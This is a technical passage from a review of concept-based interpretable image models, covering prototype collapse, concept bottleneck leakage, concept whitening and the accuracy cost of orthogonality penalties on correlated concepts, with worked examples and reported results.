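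Competition can also fail more often than it does in OPAL. Houba (2026), in *When Attention Collapses*, studied networks that separate a mixed signal, such as a sound recording, into its sources. Each "slot" in the network should find one source, and a softmax makes the slots compete for every segment of the signal. Two or more active slots still peaked on the same segment in 22% to 32% of mixtures. When the slots worked one after another without competing, the figure was 81% to 97%. It fell to between 1% and 7% when each slot also used up part of the evidence in the segments it attended to, leaving less for the next slot.

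Houba's signals are harder to divide than photographs because every segment contains several sources. If one loud source dominates the whole recording, two slots can select different segments and still represent the same source.

### Different patches, same evidence

This problem also occurs in photographs, in a milder form. A wing usually covers several patches, and five prototypes on five neighbouring wing patches get a perfect collapse score of 0. The Diversity score from Lin and Wright would partly reflect this repetition. It is 1 minus the average of overlap and unevenness, where unevenness is the Gini coefficient of the number of prototypes on each body part. These five prototypes have no overlap, but their Gini coefficient over 15 parts is 0.93, so their Diversity is 0.53. Five prototypes on five different parts get a modestly higher Diversity of 0.67, while the collapse score is 0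 in both cases.

A low collapse score doesn't require meaningful concepts either. ConvNeXt normally divides a photograph of OPAL's input size into 7 × 7 patches, and five peaks placed at random on that grid would have an average score of 5. By Huang and colleagues' consistency measure, 50.5% of OPAL's bird prototypes stay on one body part, so its peaks are not random. Removing both the softmax and the maximum lowered that share to 40.3%, but lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points. LucidPPN, which uses part masks from another network during training, reached 71.2% consistency.

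Even patches that lie far apart may depend on the same pixels. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, calculated how much of the photograph can influence one patch vector. In most of the image networks used in earlier part-prototype studies, the whole photograph can. The lowest average was about 70%, for VGG19. A prototype that peaks on the tail could therefore respond to the head.

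Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) test for this directly in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. They change only the pixels outside the box shown to the user, choosing the changes that most reduce the prototype's activation. In one of their examples, the activation dropped by 75%. Carretero and colleagues describe OPAL's boxes as the regions that drive its predictions, but their stability test uses random noise rather than targeted changes outside the box.

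*ProtoMask* (Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues, 2025) rules out such influence by cropping the photograph first. It uses a segmentation model to find regions, then passes an enlarged crop of each one through the network separately, so a prototype can respond only to what is in its crop. Accuracy on birds was 73.0% with one segmentation model and 60.1% with another, compared with 68.6% for ProtoPNet in the same study. ProtoMask still uses a diversity loss between prototypes of the same class, because two prototypes can match the same crop.

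### Equal activations on every photograph

If training with OPAL's anchor fully succeeds, every grebe photograph has the same z, with all five grebe channels at 1/√5, and every other photograph has those channels at zero. The five activations are then identical on every image, so their mean squared cosine, which the pull-away term penalises, is 1, the worst possible value.

By that measure, an ideally trained OPAL is a case of single-signal collapse, since each of the five activations indicates only whether the bird is a grebe. The reasons can differ only in their heatmaps. Real photographs won't reach the anchor exactly, but the loss falls as they get closer to it, so OPAL is poorly suited to showing that the neck mattered more than the bill in a particular photograph.

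The anchor also favours merged concepts, whereas XNN's pull-away term was neutral between separate and merged ones. In the woodpecker example from the XNN experiments, with m = 2, one prototype could represent the male's red spot and the other the stripes on a female's head. Each photograph would then activate only one of them, giving a cosine of 0.71. If both prototypes instead respond to "spot or stripes" and share the patch, the cosine is close to 1. Pairing a merged prototype with one for a feature common to both sexes, such as the wing, would give an equally high cosine.

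The same pressure applies when a part is hidden. If one of five prototypes finds nothing, the cosine can't exceed 0.89, but it can rise if that prototype responds to something else. Surplus prototypes are under the same pressure. When Carretero and colleagues used ten prototypes per class, some settled on uninformative regions or background, and accuracy on birds fell from 85.6% to 84.5%.

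## Labelled concepts that occur together: what separation costs in accuracy

Most of the networks discussed so far learn their concepts without labels, so nobody knows how similar two concepts should be. When concepts are labelled, the labels show whether they are correlated, and they often are. Beards and neckties tend to appear in the same photos, as do airplanes and sky. A penalty that pushes such concepts apart may therefore make the network less accurate.

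### Concept bottleneck models

The standard design with labels is the concept bottleneck model, which dates from 2020. Each neuron in its explanation layer has a name, such as "red eye", and the training images have labels for these concepts as well as for the class. One loss trains each neuron to be on when its concept is present and off when it is absent. Another trains the class scores, which the model computes only from the concept neurons. A user can also intervene, for example by switching off the "red eye" neuron when the bird's eye isn't red, and the model then recomputes the class.

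Labels rule out exact copies of concepts that differ in the data, but a neuron can predict its own concept perfectly and still encode others, as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out. For example, the red-eye neuron could output 0.99 for red-eyed birds with a white neck and 0.90 for other red-eyed birds. Both values count as "on", but the difference can affect the class scores. Researchers call this leakage. It spoils interventions, because switching off the red-eye neuron also deletes information about the neck.

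If two concepts are correlated enough, a neuron may predict one accurately by detecting only the other. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) gives the example of a neuron for "circular fruit" that has a low error rate although it only detects red fruit.

### When the penalty punishes a correct answer

Suppose that each of two concepts is present in a share p of the images, and both are present in a share q. Their neurons are always right, with activations of 1 or 0. Over N images, the dot product of the two activation vectors is Nq and each vector has length √(Np), so

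cos = Nq / (√(Np) · √(Np)) = q/p

If the concepts are independent, then q = p² and the cosine is p, so the basic orthogonality penalty for the pair, the squared cosine, is p². This penalty is above zero even though the concepts are unrelated and the neurons' outputs are all correct.

Subtracting each neuron's average first turns the cosine into the ordinary correlation:

r = (q − p²) / (p(1 − p))

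The table applies both formulas to correct activations.

| Each concept present in | Both present in | Cosine | Penalty, cos² | Correlation r | Centred penalty, r² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of images | 25% (independent) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0% (exact opposites) | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.25% (independent) | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 4% | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.62 |

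Independent concepts receive almost no penalty when they are rare, even without centring. When they are common, centring removes an unjustified penalty of 0.25. Centring also penalises the exact opposites in the third row, whose plain cosine is zero even though one neuron makes the other redundant. It barely changes the penalty on concepts that do occur together, especially rare ones.

For the white neck and red eye in the second row, bringing the penalty down to zero would introduce errors. If activations can't be negative, a cosine of zero means that one of the two neurons must output zero on each image with both features, so 40% of the images get a wrong answer for one concept. The centred version causes fewer errors. If the neck neuron stays correct and the eye neuron still fires on half of the images, zero correlation requires the eye neuron to be wrong on 30% of all images.

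These costs assume that neurons can only be on or off. With graded activations, subtracting 0.6 times the neck from the eye also gives zero correlation:

| | Neck and eye | Neck only | Eye only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of images | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Eye neuron as labelled | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Eye neuron, decorrelated | 0.4 | −0.6 | 1 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.2 still separates birds with a red eye from birds without one. A weighted sum doesn't lose anything either, because

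2·neck + 3·eye = 3.8·neck + 3·(eye − 0.6·neck)

Here, decorrelation changes the explanation but not the class score of any image. For a bird with both features, the neck's contribution rises from 2 to 3.8 and the eye's falls from 3 to 1.2. Accuracy can therefore stay the same even when the explanation is wrong about how much each feature mattered. In a bottleneck model, however, the penalty conflicts with the concept labels, which push the eye neuron's output back towards 1 and 0.

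Almudévar and colleagues avoid this conflict with a loss that pulls each neuron towards 3 when its concept is present and towards −3 when it is absent, whatever else the image shows. This discourages leakage, but the loss is still lowest when each neuron matches its own label, however often two labels occur together.

*When Covariance Is Not Enough* (2026) instead moves towards a stricter test of independence. Its model of single-cell data has labelled concepts and a second group of unlabelled factors. The paper compares a centred covariance penalty between the two groups with a kernel penalty, which can also detect nonlinear dependence. Neither penalty can be zero if the quantities are truly correlated.

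### Concept whitening

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, decorrelate an entire hidden layer. Their module replaces a batch normalisation layer, a standard component that rescales each neuron's activations to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It works in two steps:

1. Whitening subtracts the average μ from the layer's activation vector z and multiplies the result by a matrix W with WᵀW = Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Afterwards every axis has variance 1 and no two axes are correlated.
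2. A rotation Q turns the axes without undoing the whitening. Training picks the rotation that gives the images of concept j the highest average activation on axis j.

The concept images can come from a separate dataset. Training updates the network on the classification loss with Q fixed, and after every 20 batches it updates Q on the concept images, using a formula that keeps Q exactly orthogonal. This is a hard constraint, like AMP's, but it applies to the activations as well as the directions.

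Chen and colleagues tested the module on Places365, a set of scene photographs in 365 categories. The concepts were everyday objects, such as "bed" and "person", cropped out of photographs from another dataset. To measure separation, they took the average cosine between the layer's vectors for images of two different concepts and divided it by the typical cosine between images of the same concept. The ratio averaged 0.94 in an ordinary ResNet-18 and 0.35 with whitening. In a third network, an additional loss trained some axes to classify the concepts, but nothing decorrelated them. Its ratio was 0.85, so learning to recognise concepts did little to separate them.

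The table shows accuracy on the scenes, after one additional epoch of training with the module.

| Network | Original | With concept whitening |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6% | 53.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 54.5% | 53.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| DenseNet-161 | 55.3% | 55.5% |

Accuracy hardly changed, but the test made it easy to separate concepts without losing accuracy. Whitening followed by a rotation is invertible, so it discards no information. The network also doesn't have to classify through the named concepts, because each run in the table named only three axes, and the layer's other axes (ResNet-18 has 512 near its output) could carry whatever information those three did not. Cropping each object out of its photograph also removes much of the context in which objects occur together.

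The whitened network classified photographs of skin lesions slightly more accurately than the ordinary network, at 72.26% against 71.65%. Many axes of the ordinary network had correlations near 1 with each other. Chen and colleagues suggest that whitening acted as a regulariser and made the gradients better behaved.

They also name the method's weak point. Complete decorrelation may be too strong for concepts such as "airplane" and "sky". To see why, suppose that a layer has only these two features, and that they occur together as often as the neck and eye did above. The whitened airplane axis is then

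2.37 · (airplane − average) − 0.79 · (sky − average)

An airplane in a hangar has an activation of 1.58 on the airplane axis, compared with 0.79 for an airplane in the sky. The axis still detects airplanes, but it responds most strongly to the unusual ones. As an alternative, Chen and colleagues propose grouping concepts into broad topics and keeping the topics uncorrelated while allowing concepts within a topic to correlate, but they leave this to future work.

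### Coop-CBM: a loss that compares images

*Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models* (Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou, 2023) presents Coop-CBM, a bottleneck model with a second class output. This output is computed from the same hidden layer as the concept neurons, and its loss helps that layer learn features useful for the task. The final label still depends only on the concepts.

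To separate the concepts, Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou add what they call the concept orthogonal loss. Let qᵢ be the hidden layer's vector for image i. For every concept and every pair of images in a batch, the loss adds the cosine between qᵢ and qⱼ to one of two sums. Pairs with the same label for that concept go into d₁, and pairs with different labels go into d₂. Then

L = (1 − d₁) + λ|d₂|

Training raises d₁ and pushes d₂ towards zero. The table gives accuracy in percent on birds, on 50 kinds of animal and on images of 13 types of cancer.

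| | Birds | Animals | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, class accuracy | 82.3 | 96.2 | 51.1 |
| Jointly trained bottleneck model, class accuracy | 80.1 | 95.4 | 49.6 |
| Coop-CBM, class accuracy | 83.6 | 96.6 | 53.4 |
| Coop-CBM with the loss, class accuracy | 84.1 | 97.0 | 54.2 |
| Coop-CBM, concept accuracy | 93.9 | 95.7 | 94.2 |
| Coop-CBM with the loss, concept accuracy | 97.3 | 98.4 | 97.1 |

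The loss raised class accuracy by 0.4 to 0.8 points, though the gain on the cancer images is within the margin of error. Concept accuracy rose by about three points on all three datasets. Adding the loss to five other bottleneck models also improved their concept accuracy on the bird images.

This isn't good evidence that separating concepts helps, because the loss compares images and never compares two concepts. As long as d₂ is positive, the formula as printed pulls two images' vectors together if the share of concept labels they agree on is greater than λ/(1 + λ), and pushes them apart otherwise. At the chosen λ of 0.05, that threshold is just under 5%. Most of the 312 bird attributes are absent from any given bird, so almost any two photographs agree on far more than 5% of their labels. The loss therefore mostly clusters images, and its orthogonal part is weak. Strengthening that part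 didn't help. Class accuracy on birds was 83.6% at λ = 10, where images need to agree on 91% of their labels before the loss pulls them together.

The same reading explains a test in which Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou copied between 10% and 100% of the bird concepts and added the copies to the labels. Class accuracy stayed between 83.2% and 83.9%. Copying a label only makes the loss count the same pairs of images twice, so there is little reason to expect a large effect, and the experiment doesn't show that the loss can separate correlated concepts. A score for how much each concept reveals about the others gives more direct evidence. It was 0.14 for Coop-CBM with the loss and 0.19 for a jointly trained bottleneck model (lower is better), but these two models also differ in the second class output.

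*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) examined the version of the bird dataset that most bottleneck models use, which gives every photograph of a species the same concept labels, chosen by majority vote. A model that recognises the species can therefore get every label right without detecting any of the concepts. The shared labels match those for the individual photographs only about 82% of the time, so a model can score well above that only by predicting features that aren't visible.

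Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou prepared their labels in a similar way but kept all 312 attributes. If their labels are also identical within a species, the concept orthogonal loss pulls photographs of the same species together most strongly. That would make species easier to recognise, which would raise concept accuracy without separating any concepts.

Saralajew and colleagues also estimated how much the concepts can contribute to accuracy. A classifier given the true concept labels for each photograph identified only 37.5% of the birds correctly, while common bottleneck models exceed 70%. The labels are noisy, so 37.5% isn't a strict upper limit, but half-point differences in accuracy between such models are weak evidence about their concepts.

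### Orthogonal directions in a frozen network

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, separate the directions that represent concepts inside a classifier without changing the classifier itself. They start from concept activation vectors. The vector for "necktie" points from the average hidden-layer activation for images without a necktie to the average for images with one.

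Such directions can overlap even if the network stores the concepts separately. Suppose one feature of the layer detects neckties and another detects mustaches, and the two occur together as often as the neck and eye did. A mustache is present in 80% of the images with a necktie and 20% of those without. The average difference for "necktie" is therefore 1 on the necktie feature and 0.6 on the mustache feature. The directions are (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1), with a cosine of 0.88, although the features are orthogonal.

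Erogullari and colleagues fit all the directions together and add the penalty that TesNet uses for prototypes:

L = L_CAV + α · ‖CCᵀ − I‖²

Each row of C is one concept direction, and L_CAV measures how well the directions fit the labelled images. In the example, the closest orthogonal pair is (1, 0) and (0, 1), which recovers the two features. The correct answer isn't penalized here because only the directions have to be orthogonal, not the activations, so neckties and mustaches can still occur together in any number of images.

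The main test used 40 labelled attributes of celebrity faces. The original directions fell into two groups, one for attributes common among men and the other for those common among women. The team used AUROC, the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it, to check that each direction still detected its concept. After 300 epochs, the directions were almost perfectly orthogonal and the average AUROC had fallen only slightly. The average AUROC had risen at first, perhaps because fitting the directions together made better use of the layer.

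The outcome depended on α, which the team varied from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰. Values between about 10⁻⁴ and 1 gave full orthogonality with an average AUROC at least as high as without the penalty. Much larger values made AUROC drop steeply, because the penalty then outweighs the fit and nearly any set of orthogonal directions is acceptable. The middle range probably works partly because there are far more dimensions than concepts.

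The averages also obscure differences between concepts. Separation helped "pale skin" the most and hurt "young" the most, while "black hair" became more orthogonal without any change in AUROC. Within each of the two blocks, some concepts improved and others got worse. The team offers a weighted version of the penalty, which can focus on chosen pairs and leave the rest mostly alone.

Separate concept directions are most useful for changing an image or a decision. In one experiment with an image generator, moving a face along the original necktie direction also added a mustache and glasses. The orthogonal direction added the necktie with much less of either.

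In another experiment, 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others had a date stamped on them, so a classifier learned to use the date as a sign of blond hair. A white box appeared on half of the dated photographs and a tenth of the rest. Removing the original date direction from the classifier's activations improved its accuracy only slightly on photographs that all had a date, and clearly reduced it on clean ones. Removing the orthogonal direction instead gave good accuracy on both. Separation improved accuracy here because removing the original direction also removed information that the classifier needed.

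### Lost information or lost redundancy?

One view is that separating concepts removes information the classifier uses. In *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, Sinha and Zhang (2025) argue that models without concept labels are especially likely to lose accuracy, mainly because their concepts are heavily regularised. They cite SENN, BotCL and Q-SENN but make no measurements of their own. Their worked example is SENN's stability penalty, which isn't an orthogonality penalty. BotCL and Q-SENN hardly support a claim about separation, since their separation losses didn't reduce accuracy at the usual settings.

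The case against separating concepts is stronger in models with labelled concepts, because correlations between those concepts are informative. *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) describes coloured digits, where a model that knows which colours go with which numbers can use colour as a second way to identify the number. In that paper, stronger correlations also made interventions more effective. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes that concepts sometimes encode information about one another because this can improve label accuracy.

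If the eye is hidden in a tenth of the photographs, an eye neuron that depends only on the eye performs at chance on those and reaches a concept accuracy of 95%. One that falls back on the neck is right on 80% of them and reaches 98%, but it then indicates a red eye in photographs where no eye is visible. A drop in concept accuracy after separation may therefore mean that the neuron no longer relies on the neck.

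Complete separation can also harm accuracy. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) considers models with a side channel, an extra path for information that the labelled concepts lack. In its example, the concepts are sufficient for the task, and the side channel determines which rule is applied to them. If the side channel had to be independent of the concepts, it would carry no relevant information, the choice of rule would be random, and accuracy would fall sharply.

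Separation may instead improve accuracy by removing repetition and freeing capacity. The best evidence comes from networks with few concepts per class, such as the SLDD-Model and AMP, which were both less accurate without the part of their design that separates concepts. In larger representations, separation seems to have little effect on accuracy. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) applied an increasingly strict orthogonality penalty to the features of a language model with two billion parameters and found no significant change in its accuracy on school mathematics problems.

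Which effect is larger also depends on what the concept list leaves out. *Concept frustration* (2026) derives the accuracy of the best possible classifier that sees only the known concepts, in a simplified statistical model where unknown concepts also matter. A known concept can stand in for an unknown one it correlates with, which raises accuracy if both point towards the same class and lowers it if they point towards different classes. For example, a list of bird parts that omits habitat could lose accuracy under strict separation if some of the parts had been standing in for water or forest.

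A model can also use correlations between concepts without encoding them in its neurons. *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found that interventions on a bottleneck model for acute respiratory distress syndrome corrected more errors when they took these correlations into account. If a user confirms that the grebe has a white neck, a red eye is 80% likely. A model could look this up in a table of how often the labels occur together, while its eye neuron still responds only to the eye.
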